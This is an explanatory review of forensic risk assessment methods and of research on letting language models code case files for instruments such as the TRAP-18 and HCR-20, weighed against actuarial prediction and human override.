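# AI in forensic risk assessment: which clinical judgements can be delegated and which need a human gatekeeper

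## How a forensic risk assessment is made

In a forensic risk assessment, a professional judges how likely a person is to cause harm, under what conditions, and what would reduce that risk, to inform a legal or secure-care decision. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists do most of this work, and courts, parole boards and secure hospitals act on their opinions. The harm is usually violence or a new offence, including sexual offences. Researchers have recently begun to give parts of the work to language models, which are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that are trained on text and respond to written instructions. Whether this is sensible depends a good deal on the task, because risk assessment includes several quite different ones.

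### The decisions, and what an error costs

A judge may want a risk opinion before sentencing, and a parole board may want one before releasing a prisoner early. Secure hospitals, which are locked psychiatric hospitals for patients who have offended or whom staff consider dangerous, need opinions throughout a patient's stay. *Expertise, Structured Professional Judgement and Risk Assessment* (Davoren and Kennedy, 2024) lists triage, leave and conditional discharge among the occasions for structured judgement.

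The legal setting changes what a discharge opinion means. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Sweden a criminal court can impose forensic psychiatric care with no fixed end, and courts then decide on discharge from the patient's current risk, clinical state and progress in treatment. In England, many patients move from a secure ward to ordinary psychiatric services with no further forensic oversight, while a smaller group lives in the community under restriction orders.

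In threat assessment, police or intelligence officers judge whether someone who may have committed no offence will carry out an attack. The time scale is often days or weeks, rather than the years a parole board considers.

Overestimating and underestimating risk both do harm. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) lists the consequences of overestimating it: more surveillance, stigma, sentences longer than necessary, and money spent on interventions that may themselves do harm. Underestimating it can lead to premature release and new victims. Underestimates are easier to notice, because a release that ends in an assault comes to light, whereas someone detained unnecessarily in hospital has little chance to prove the forecast wrong. Even after release, when a "high-risk" patient harms nobody, either the assessment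 was wrong or the supervision worked, and outcome data rarely separate the two (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*).

### Nine steps

Practice varies between countries and services, but most full assessments contain the same steps. Suppose a tribunal must decide whether to discharge a 38-year-old man who stabbed a neighbour during a psychotic episode six years ago.

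1. Gather the records. The psychologist collects police reports, court judgments, earlier psychiatric reports and ward notes. Gaps are common. Minoudis, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3*, studied routine assessments in British prisons and secure hospitals and found at least one missing item rating in 37 of 225 cases, because clinicians sometimes had no case history to go on.

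2. Interview. She talks to the man, watches how he answers, and may speak to nurses or relatives. Some of what she needs exists in no file, such as whether he now regards the voices he heard as part of an illness.

3. Code the items. For each risk factor on a list she decides from the records and interview whether it is present, partly present or absent. Static factors are past facts that treatment cannot change, such as the stabbing. Dynamic factors, such as insight or substance use, can change.

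4. Weigh the items. A patchy work history may matter little in this case, and the fact that he stopped his medication a month before the stabbing may matter a great deal.

5. Write the risk formulation, an explanation of why this person might be violent, in which situations, and what would prevent it. Hers might run: when he drinks he stops his medication, he then comes to believe that neighbours are spying on him, and he attacks whoever is nearest.

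6. State a risk level, in words (low, moderate, high) or as a probability over a stated period.

7. Plan management. The plan could include medication by injection, supervised housing, alcohol testing and a list of early warning signs for the community team.

8. Write the report, keeping what the records contain apart from what she infers from them.

9. Testify. Lawyers may question her on any of the earlier steps. They seldom attack the instrument itself, at least in the case of the HCR-20, a widely used guide to violence risk. *Violence Risk Assessment With the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* reports a search of case law from seven countries since 2013 that turned up 546 cases referring to the tool. Parties challenged it in 4.03 per cent of them, or about 22 cases, and no court ruled the assessment inadmissible.

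Research has covered these steps unevenly. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a narrative review of 206 papers, includes 21 studies of the current version, 18 of which examined the coding of risk factors. None of the 21 examined management planning or scenario planning, in which the assessor imagines how future violence might come about. The evidence is therefore concentrated around step 3, and the reviewers found none for step 7.

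### Unstructured judgement, actuarial tools and structured professional judgement

Assessors differ mainly in how they carry out steps 3 and 4. In unstructured judgement, the professional draws on training and experience to choose which facts to look at and combine them in her head. Two colleagues may therefore consider different facts, and nobody can reconstruct afterwards how either reached a conclusion.

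An actuarial tool uses a fixed rule to turn a fixed set of facts into a score. Its developers decided in advance how much each fact counts, usually from data on people whose later offences they knew, and the user only supplies the facts. Many of these tools come with a table of reoffending rates for earlier groups with each score. A user who thinks the result is wrong for a particular case may depart from it, which practitioners call an override.

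Structured professional judgement (SPJ) lies in between. The assessor must consider every risk factor on a list, but she weighs them without a formula and reaches the final judgement herself.

There is fairly good evidence that structure makes risk assessments more accurate. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, and the advantage remained after they allowed for risk of bias in the studies.

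The choice between actuarial tools and SPJ is less clear. *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* (2026) reports that both predict about equally well, and that treatment services typically prefer SPJ because individual factors can feed into a treatment plan. The comparison calls for some caution, because 176 of the 191 studies of the HCR-20's second version in the narrative review above relied on totals that researchers had calculated from the item scores. SPJ guidelines do not ask clinicians to add up the scores. Much of the published support for SPJ therefore concerns an improvised actuarial scale made of SPJ items, and bears only indirectly on the clinician's final judgement.

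### Four instruments

The HCR-20 V3 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20, Version 3) is an SPJ guide to violence risk. It has 10 historical items, such as earlier violence, relationships, employment and substance use; 5 clinical items on recent functioning, such as insight; and 5 risk-management items on how the person is likely to fare under the plans for his future, such as his living situation. The *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) gives each item two ratings, presence and relevance. Presence is rated no, partial or yes. Relevance, which is how much the factor matters to this person's violence or to managing it, is rated low, moderate or high. The manual also guides the user through formulation, scenarios, management plans and the communication of risk (Simon Fraser University, *HCR-20 (Version 3)*). Researchers often convert the presence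 ratings to 0, 1 or 2 and add them up to a total out of 40.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. The assessor scores 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Clinicians use it widely in risk assessment, although its author, Robert Hare, designed it to measure personality. The assessor can score some items, such as juvenile delinquency, from events recorded in the person's file. For others, such as superficial charm or lack of remorse, the assessor has to judge the person's manner and sincerity.

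The Static-99R is an actuarial tool for men who have committed a sexual offence. It has ten items, including age at release, earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Total scores range from −3 to 12. An assessor can complete it from records alone.

The TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) is an SPJ guide for threat assessment. Its 10 distal characteristics are longer-standing features, such as a personal grievance or dependence on a virtual community. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes its 8 proximal warning behaviours as patterns of change that may be evidence of accelerating risk. They include "pathway" (research, planning or preparation for an attack) and "last resort" (signs that the person sees violence as the only option left). *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applies the TRAP-18 to Robert Bowers, who murdered eleven worshippers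 in Pittsburgh in 2018, and finds 6 of the 8 warning behaviours and 7 of the 10 distal characteristics.

That count was made in hindsight, and the rest of the evidence on how well the TRAP-18 identifies attackers also comes from cases whose outcomes were already known. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, whose review covers work up to the end of 2021, found a strong pooled correlation between TRAP-18 ratings and violent outcomes (r = 0.62), but results varied widely between studies. None of the studies they reviewed tested a forecast of extremist violence made beforehand. The reviewers still regard such tools as useful checklists.

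### Measuring agreement

If two trained people code the same file differently, at least one of them is wrong, so researchers usually check agreement first. Raw percentages mislead here because raters agree to some extent by luck. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ the proportion that chance alone would produce. Say two raters agree on 80 of 100 files and each marks the factor present in half of them. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

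The correction for chance matters most for items that nearly everyone has. If each rater marks a factor present in 90 files out of 100, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. Forensic samples contain such items. In the British study by Minoudis and colleagues, history of violence had an average rating of 1.95 out of 2, so a rater who marked it present every time without reading the file would have agreed with the clinicians on almost every case.

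For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed, rather than from differences between raters and other error. If PCL-R totals have a variance of 60, with 48 from differences between the people assessed and 12 from raters and other error, the ICC is 48/60 = 0.80.

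Field reliability is agreement between assessors in real cases, where time is short and files are incomplete. It can be well below the agreement research teams achieve. For extremism tools, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues report kappas of 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings and 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two field studies. A similar gap appears when the PCL-R is used in court. Field reliability is often unknown because a single clinician completes the assessment, leaving no second rating to compare.

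### Measuring accuracy

Two assessors can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so predictive accuracy has to be measured separately from agreement. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not. With an AUC of 0.70, the person who reoffended has the higher score in 70% of such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

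The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged. Calibration is how closely the estimates match actual reoffending rates. Of 100 people given a 20 per cent risk, about 20 should reoffend. If only 10 do, the tool overstates the risk by a factor of two.

The practical meaning of both depends on the base rate, the proportion of the whole group who reoffend within the period. Ogonah and colleagues cite a rate of about 12 per cent for violent reconviction within two years of leaving forensic psychiatric care. At that rate, predicting "no violence" for every patient would be right about 88 times in 100 but would identify none of the patients who are later reconvicted.

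*Predictive Validity of the Static-99 and Static-99R in Switzerland*, a small study, followed 142 men for five years and found an AUC of 0.81 for the Static-99R, which is high for this field. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Static-99R score | Committed a new sexual offence | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13 | 51 | 64 |
| Below 4 | 1 | 77 | 78 |
| All | 14 | 128 | 142 |

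Of the 78 men with a low score, 77 committed no new sexual offence, so a low score was very reassuring. A high score was much weaker evidence that a man would reoffend, since four out of five men with one did not. The low base rate, about 10 per cent, causes this weakness, and coding the items more skilfully would not remove it.

Accuracy is usually lower than in the Swiss sample. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients discharged from forensic hospitals in 12 countries. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs were 0.64 for the Static-99 (the predecessor of the Static-99R), 0.69 for both the second version of the HCR-20 and the VRAG, an actuarial violence tool, and 0.72 for the HCR-20's ten historical items alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order means little. There were too few suitable studies of the HCR-20's third version to pool. The reviewers rated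 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, and only one study reported calibration. In *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R*, Au, Naeem and colleagues (2026) still describe the revised VRAG as underexamined across offender populations.

Established tools rank people by risk clearly better than chance, but they make many mistakes about individuals. For most of these tools, it is uncertain whether a stated percentage is right for the population being assessed. Any software that takes over part of the work has to be compared with this performance and with the reliability of busy clinicians in the field, rather than with perfection.

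### Two kinds of software

People in this field use "AI" to mean two things that work differently. One is a statistical model trained on outcomes. Its developers take data on people whose later offences are known and fit weights to a set of predictors. The model then computes the probability that a new person will offend. This is the actuarial method, sometimes with more complex mathematics.

FoVOx, a Swedish tool for patients leaving forensic psychiatric care, uses 12 routinely collected facts, such as age, sex, earlier violent crime and diagnosis, to estimate the probability of violent reoffending within 12 or 24 months. When Sivak and colleagues applied it to 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023, the AUC was 0.69 at 12 months and 0.71 at 24 months, down from 0.77 in the data used to develop it. Calibration was generally good. An updated version reaches 0.77 again, but in its own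 development sample, so some of that gain will probably disappear in new patients too.

Somebody has to decide whether a service should miss more people who go on to reoffend violently or wrongly flag more who do not, and no model can settle that choice. In the FoVOx figures, treating everyone above a 5 per cent risk as a concern identifies 90 per cent of those who reoffend violently within 24 months, but correctly clears only 35 per cent of the others. Raising the threshold to 20 per cent identifies 22 per cent and clears 93 per cent.

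Machine-learning models, which learn more complicated patterns from data, belong to the same family. *Artificial intelligence in forensic mental health* (Olawade, Ayoola and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which three of eight machine-learning studies of violence had an AUC above 0.80, though settings and samples varied widely. In *Artificial intelligence in forensic psychiatry*, Blott, Hind and colleagues (2025) judge that such models have limited clinical use, partly because of a lack of testing on new populations.

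Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text and then to follow instructions, and usually nobody has fitted it to reoffending data. A user can give it a case file and the definitions of a tool's items, and it returns a code for each item with a written reason. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) tried this with the TRAP-18. They saw promise in the extraction of facts and the consistency of coding, but thought agreement between raters would not be good enough without clearer item criteria and more simulations. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* is a similar pilot comparison for the HCR-20 V3.

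The two kinds of software therefore do different parts of the work. A statistical model weighs the facts in step 4 and supplies a figure for step 6, but somebody must first give it those facts. A language model can supply them from the records (steps 1 and 3), and it can also draft a formulation or a report. The two can be combined, with a language model coding the ten Static-99R items and the published rule adding them up. If a coding error changes the score, a reader can trace it back to the file. The published table of reoffending rates still applies to the score, provided that the language model codes the items as the original raters did. If a user instead asks the language model directly for a probability of violence, there is no such table for the answer, and its AUC and calibration are unknown until someone follows up enough real people to measure them.

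## The first view: let AI code the file and keep a human gatekeeper

One approach is to let a language model search the records and code the items, while a trained professional keeps the overall judgement. Acklin, Topping and colleagues set out this view most fully in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, their 2025 case study of ChatGPT-4o and the TRAP-18. They describe the AI as a digital assistant and the people who check its work as gatekeepers.

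### The case for delegating the coding

Coding a case file strains human memory. An assessor using the TRAP-18 has to apply 18 definitions, some of them a long paragraph, and may come across the sentence that settles item 14 while she is thinking about item 3. Acklin and colleagues start from the limits of working memory, which holds little information and only briefly, while case files are often very long. A language model can compare the whole text with every definition and repeat the process an hour later with no fatigue effect. In their study, the two human raters took 3 hours and 2.5 hours to code a single case, while ChatGPT-4o took less than two minutes.

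Acklin and colleagues' other main argument concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. A psychologist who decides on page 5 that a man is a harmless crank may read the next 200 pages as proof of it. They suggest using the AI to find facts that challenge the assessor's theory of the case. They recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence work in which the analyst sets out rival explanations and looks for evidence against each. The psychologist could ask the AI for everything in the file that counts against her view that the man is harmless, and then for everything that counts against the view that he is dangerous.

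This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because it gives the software a job that people do badly. The paper goes too far in suggesting that AI could help to integrate large amounts of material "without bias", since it later warns that biased or incomplete case material will produce unreliable results.

Item codes are also fairly easy to check. The researchers told ChatGPT-4o to give its evidence and a justification with each code. For example, the item "leakage" means that the person has told a third party of an intent to do harm. If ChatGPT-4o marks it present and cites a social media post, a reviewer can look up the post. The reviewer can't check an item's weight this way, because the file doesn't record how much a divorce, for instance, matters to a man's risk of violence.

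Acklin and colleagues write that, within any SPJ framework, weighting and integrating the risk factors are "the obligation of the professional". They give no argument for this claim, which is true of SPJ by definition but will not persuade anyone who would prefer a formula.

An example in the American Board of Professional Psychology's *AI, Mental Health, and Forensics* (2025) gives a more practical reason. The psychologist Seth Kunen describes how ChatGPT-4 handled the case of a woman with bipolar disorder who became manic after starting an antidepressant and then committed financial misconduct. ChatGPT-4 correctly noted that an antidepressant without a mood stabiliser could have set off the mania. When asked about reoffending, it gave probabilities even though it had no information about her criminal history, substance use, social support or adherence to treatment. It also reasoned as if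 everyone with bipolar disorder behaves alike. One exchange with an old model proves little about current ones. Still, an assessor's item-by-item coding can reveal missing facts that a single probability hides.

The argument for letting AI search large files is stronger than the evidence for it. In the TRAP-18 study, ChatGPT-4o coded a 2,850-word summary, perhaps six pages, that one of the researchers, Kailey Topping, had compiled. A person had therefore already done the retrieval that makes long files burdensome. The study did not test whether a language model would find the one relevant nursing note in 900 pages.

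### Why the gate is provisional

Acklin and colleagues want the whole threat assessment team to act as human gatekeepers "until multiple studies demonstrate" that AI is reliable and valid for planning threat management. They had studied one case, and ChatGPT-4o did not always give the same codes when they repeated the task. On this reasoning, human checking is a precaution against an unknown error rate, and enough good evidence could remove the need for it.

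They do not specify how many studies or what level of accuracy would be enough. The condition also concerns management plans, which they did not ask either ChatGPT-4o or the human raters to produce. Further studies of coding would therefore not meet the condition, even if the results were favourable.

The two reasons for keeping a human in charge are also in tension. If weighing the evidence in a case is a professional obligation, a human must always do it, however good the software becomes. If a human is needed only because evidence on AI is lacking, AI could eventually do the weighing too. The paper contains both positions. It says that, once AI has proved a reliable coder, it is easy to conceive of an app with "direct output of risk determinations and management propositions". But reliable coding would show only that software can find the facts in a file, not that it can judge what they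 mean together.

J. Reid Meloy, one of the paper's authors, developed and owns the TRAP-18 and declares income from an exclusive licence to its publisher, MultiHealth Systems (MHS), for training and publications. The MHS product page, *TRAP-18*, directs new users to buy an online training course. The paper's advice that human raters need training in the instrument is sensible, but it also serves his commercial interests, as would evidence that the TRAP-18 works well with AI.

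Meloy was not one of the raters. Marvin Acklin, who conceived the project, supplied the gold-standard codes, and a third author, Julia Kupper, was the second rater. They report their disagreements, including several that reflect badly on the wording of the items, but a replication by people with no stake in the instrument would be stronger evidence.

Requiring a trained gatekeeper also assumes that a service has one. Riedman reports a study of school threats that proposes using language models alongside humans or, in rural and under-resourced schools that lack trained experts, as the sole assessor. Acklin and colleagues' rule would forbid sole use. A fair argument for allowing it is that such a school would otherwise rely on an untrained head teacher. The study also found that pooled scores from language models varied less than human ratings, which shows that the scores were more consistent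 but not that they were more accurate. A school with no expert would struggle to notice when the scores are consistently wrong, so the places that would benefit most from fast AI coding are often the least able to supervise it.

### One file through the five steps

Acklin and colleagues set out a five-step procedure, which they consider suitable for any forensic task with items to code, including the Static-99R and the HCR-20 V3. An invented file shows how it would work. A university's threat assessment team is worried about a 31-year-old former laboratory technician who lost his job a year ago and blames the dean. He has threatened nobody, but since the spring he has written to newspapers about her almost every day, and he has stopped looking for work and seeing his friends.

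In step one, a psychologist on the team reads the file and codes all 18 items from the manual before she sees any AI output. She marks seven present and eleven absent. Only one of the seven, fixation, is a proximal warning behaviour. Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, together with a decline in social or working life. This code matters because under the TRAP-18 one warning behaviour is enough to call for active management, while distal characteristics alone call for monitoring. She marks "dependence on the virtual community" absent because, although the man posts on a forum for dismissed university staff, she has not noticed any replies.

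In step two, she removes identifying details and gives the AI the same material, with written definitions and fixed instructions. The definitions are necessary. Before the study, ChatGPT-4o could describe the TRAP-18 in general terms but got the indicators wrong, so the researchers wrote a 2,430-word teaching guide.

The instructions also matter. The study allowed ChatGPT-4o to code a factor as "unknown", but also told it to rate a factor absent if the evidence was unclear. When a file is incomplete, the second instruction makes a person seem lower-risk because information is missing. A service that copies the procedure would do better to omit that instruction.

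Step three is the comparison. The AI marks eight items present. It agrees with the psychologist on 17 of the 18 and differs on the virtual community, which it marks present, citing the forum posts. Observed agreement is 17/18, or 0.944. Chance agreement, from the two sets of totals, is (7 × 8 + 11 × 10) / 18² = 0.512, so

κ = (0.944 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.89

Kappa treats every item alike, so even a value as high as this one can hide a disagreement that changes how the man is managed. If the two had agreed that the forum item was absent, and the AI had instead marked fixation absent, kappa would have been 0.88, practically the same. But the AI's codes would have moved him from active management to monitoring. The list of disagreements is therefore more useful to the psychologist than the coefficient.

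The forum dispute comes partly from the item itself. Its title refers to dependence, but the teaching guide defines it only as using the internet for interaction or learning. In the real case, the two human raters disagreed on the same item for much the same reason. One marked it absent because the man's online messages were all one-way, and the other marked it present because he had sent emails and posted on social media.

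In step four the psychologist runs the AI several more times on identical material. Suppose that in five runs it marks the forum item present three times and absent twice, and codes every other item the same way each time. She learns that the definition or the evidence is ambiguous, but she cannot treat the split as a 60 per cent chance that the item is present, or settle the matter by majority vote. A stable code doesn't prove much either, because the model could misread a date in the same way in all five runs.

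In step five, the human evaluates the AI's work and makes the final determination. The psychologist returns to the forum material and finds, in an appendix she had skimmed, forty private messages between the technician and another member, who tells him that the dean deserves to be punished. She changes her code to "present" and records the reason. More importantly, the team can now investigate who this other member is and what he has been urging. The psychologist then weighs the evidence without the AI, and in her final judgement gives the fixation and these messages far more weight than the lost job.

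The procedure leaves a lot to her discretion. It sets no minimum kappa and no rule for deciding which disagreements need a third opinion. It also flags only the items on which the codes differ, so if she and the AI had both overlooked the private messages, they would have agreed on the item and nothing would have prompted her to look again.

It saves no coding time, because she has already spent her three hours when the AI starts. For a few extra minutes, the service gets a second rating, which most assessments in the field lack. This is quality control more than delegation, which would begin later, if the AI had coded enough files alongside human raters for the service to trust it with the first reading.

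### Letting the AI go first

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a 2025 pilot study by Shai Farber, ends with a proposal for the reverse order. The AI would first write a report that flags the main historical factors and gives a baseline score. The clinician would then add her own observations, consider recent change and context that the AI may have missed, and write the final assessment. Farber insists that the AI is a support tool and does not make the decision.

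Having the AI code the file first saves much more time. The psychologist in the technician's case would start with 18 codes and their page references, and could spend her three hours on the doubtful items and an interview. Clinicians who start from the same codes would probably also agree more in their final ratings.

The drawback is that she would read the AI's coding before forming her own view. If the AI had missed the private messages and marked the forum item absent, she would have had little reason to open the appendix. The general worry is anchoring, where a first figure pulls a later judgement towards it. Farber sees some benefit in anchoring, because a steady AI score might limit the drift of subjective opinion.

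Whether it is a benefit depends on how accurate the anchoring score is, and his results give some cause for doubt because the AI models rated risk higher than the clinicians did and relied more on history. Clinicians in a service that used his order might often have to justify lowering the AI's score. If they didn't lower it, they would agree more closely partly because they shared the same error.

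Farber also delegates more of the task to AI than Acklin and colleagues do. Producing a baseline risk score already requires weighing some of the evidence, even if the clinician may revise the score. According to a correction the journal added in December 2025, the AI models in his study never received the HCR-20 V3 manual or any of its text. They worked from the case descriptions and general instructions, without the item-by-item definitions that Acklin and colleagues found necessary for the TRAP-18.

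Neither study fully tested its own proposal. Farber's clinicians and AI models assessed the cases separately, so no clinician ever revised an AI draft. Acklin and colleagues did not compare final judgements made with and without the AI's codes. For now, the human-first order looks safer and the AI-first order looks like less work for clinicians, but both claims rest mainly on reasoning.

### A prototype that goes beyond coding

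*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, a later paper in the proceedings of the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, builds on the earlier work on coding and describes a prototype that simulates a full TRAP-18 evaluation. The developers used LangChain and LangGraph, software for linking language-model calls so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The prototype codes the indicators, writes justifications, estimates probabilities by a Bayesian method and drafts a narrative risk formulation. The paper reports high consistency with human raters on the proximal warning behaviours and strong agreement across workflows that combine several models.

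The justifications fit the gatekeeper view well, since they give a reviewer something to check, provided she checks the file and does not simply judge whether the explanation sounds plausible. The probabilities are a different matter. A Bayesian estimate starts from the odds of an attack before anyone considers the indicators, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each indicator:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

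The likelihood ratio measures how much more common an indicator is among attackers than among other people who come to a team's attention. Suppose one in 1,000 people who come to a team's attention goes on to attack, and an indicator is five times as common among attackers as among the rest. For someone with that indicator, the odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A second indicator with the same ratio would raise the probability to 2.4 per cent, but only if the two are independent. If nearly everyone with one of them also has the other, the probability stays near 0.5 per cent.

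Some TRAP-18 indicators overlap. For example, "fixation" and "changes in thinking and emotion" may describe the same few months of a man's life. The starting odds are uncertain, and the likelihood ratios would have to come from retrospective studies. A percentage calculated from such inputs can easily look more exact than it is.

It also gives the instrument a new purpose. According to the teaching guide from the 2025 study, the TRAP-18 is meant to help a team decide who should receive attention first, not to predict who will commit an act of terrorism.

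The table compares the two proposals with the prototype.

| Task | Acklin and colleagues | Farber | *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence and coding items | Human first, then AI | AI flags the main historical factors; clinician adds recent change and context | AI |
| Overall score or probability | Human | AI baseline, which the clinician may revise | AI |
| Risk formulation | Human | Clinician | AI draft |

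The conference paper presents all this as collaboration between humans and AI, and a professional could still refuse to sign the result. But her task would be harder than under the five-step procedure, where she compares individual codes with the file. The prototype gives her a finished assessment, in which the probability and the narrative may both depend on codes she has not yet checked. If the psychologist in the technician's case changed the forum item at that point, somebody would have to recalculate the probability and rewrite any part of the narrative that relied on the old code.

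## The second view: let the algorithm weigh the evidence too

Under the five-step procedure, the psychologist uses software to check her coding and then weighs the evidence alone. Seventy years of research suggest that weighing the evidence is the part of the job she does worst. The second view is that a formula should do it instead, and that the professional should have little freedom to change the result, because people are good at noticing facts about a person but poor at combining them into a forecast.

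### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists distinguish two ways of turning facts into a forecast. In clinical prediction, someone thinks about the evidence and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table combines the facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they know of, a 1928 parole study. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders in Illinois and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

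Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics later proved faulty and it should have been a draw. In all the others, the formula did at least as well.

The 1996 paper extended the count to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It treated a difference as decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8 (about 6 per cent), and neither was in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per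 cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

Grove and Meehl left out any study in which the formula used facts that the clinicians lacked, and in most of the remaining studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, so a lack of information does not explain why they did worse. Experience and professional training made little or no difference. The eight studies in which the clinicians did better had no subject or type of clinician in common, so they do not show that clinical judgement is reliably better in any particular field.

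In almost half the studies, however, humans and algorithms were about equally accurate. A fair summary is that human weighing seldom improved accuracy and often reduced it. The studies also covered subjects far from forensic work, such as bankruptcy and job training.

The more serious difficulty in applying this research to forensic work is that the algorithms outperformed informal judgement. A psychologist using the HCR-20 V3 must consider 20 listed factors before she reaches a view, so she is better placed than Burgess's psychiatrists were. As the first section explained, actuarial tools and SPJ predict about equally well, although much of the evidence for SPJ comes from item scores that researchers added up. The older research therefore gives good reason to distrust unaided weighing of the evidence, but weaker reason to distrust the final judgement in SPJ.

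### The argument, premise by premise

The case for limiting the professional's role has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, and a person does not.
2. Inconsistency lowers accuracy.
3. When people override a rule, they usually make its predictions worse.
4. A professional with a free veto, meaning that she may override the rule whenever she disagrees with it, will therefore lower the accuracy of the whole process.

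Premise 1 is true by definition for an equation, which gives the same fact the same weight every time. A psychologist, however, might give a man's lost job a lot of weight on Monday and very little on Thursday without noticing the change.

Measurement theory gives the cost of this inconsistency, provided that it is random:

r = r₀ × √reliability

Here r₀ is the correlation her judgements would have with the outcome if she applied her own weights perfectly consistently, r is their actual correlation with the outcome, and reliability is the share of the variation in her judgements that is not noise. If r₀ is 0.40 and reliability is 0.50, r falls to 0.28. A formula that copied her weights would bring the correlation back to 0.40. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinics without a suitable tool do something similar by pooling the local experts' opinions into a formal procedure. They expect the procedure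 to do as well as the experts, and probably somewhat better.

The choice of factors matters much more than their weights. The same paper cites a large body of work in which equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well. But a rule whose factors are unrelated to risk would be useless, even if it were perfectly consistent.

The gap between people and algorithms also seems to widen as the number of facts grows. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* describes two experiments with volunteers who read short descriptions of defendants. In the first, from Dartmouth in 2018, 400 people with little or no expertise saw seven risk factors for each defendant and were right about 63 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for commercial software. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley then added ten factors and stopped telling volunteers after each case whether they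 had been right. The volunteers were right about 60 per cent of the time, while the risk tools reached 89 per cent in some tests. The researchers concluded that the models had made better use of the extra facts, not that the facts had confused people. The volunteers were not forensic psychologists, though, and accuracy near 90 per cent can be easy to reach when few people reoffend.

People can still carry out the earlier steps. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' own impressions, some of them highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45 per cent. The psychiatrists' impressions were evidently useful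 inputs, even though the staff combined what they knew badly.

In a modern version, a psychologist, or a language model under her supervision, would code the items, and a published rule would add them up. The total would still depend on her observations, but she could not change it. This differs from the first view mainly when she thinks the total is wrong.

### What happens when professionals override

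Most correctional tools let the assessor change the risk level produced by the score. For example, prison and probation staff use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) to score an offender's risks and needs, and may then raise or lower the resulting risk level.

In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) tested the tool on people who had committed sexual offences. The AUC was 0.77 for any new offence and 0.74 each for violence and a new sexual offence. Allowing assessors to override the numerical risk level reduced accuracy, particularly for this group. Assessors raised the level much more often than they lowered it, and they drew on characteristics unrelated to risk.

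The low base rate helps to explain why raising people's risk category made the assessments less accurate. Only 3.73 per cent of the group committed a new sexual offence. If assessors moved 100 average members into a higher category because their original crimes were disturbing, about 96 of them would not commit another sexual offence. Those 96 would be grouped with people who really were more dangerous, so the categories would separate the two less well.

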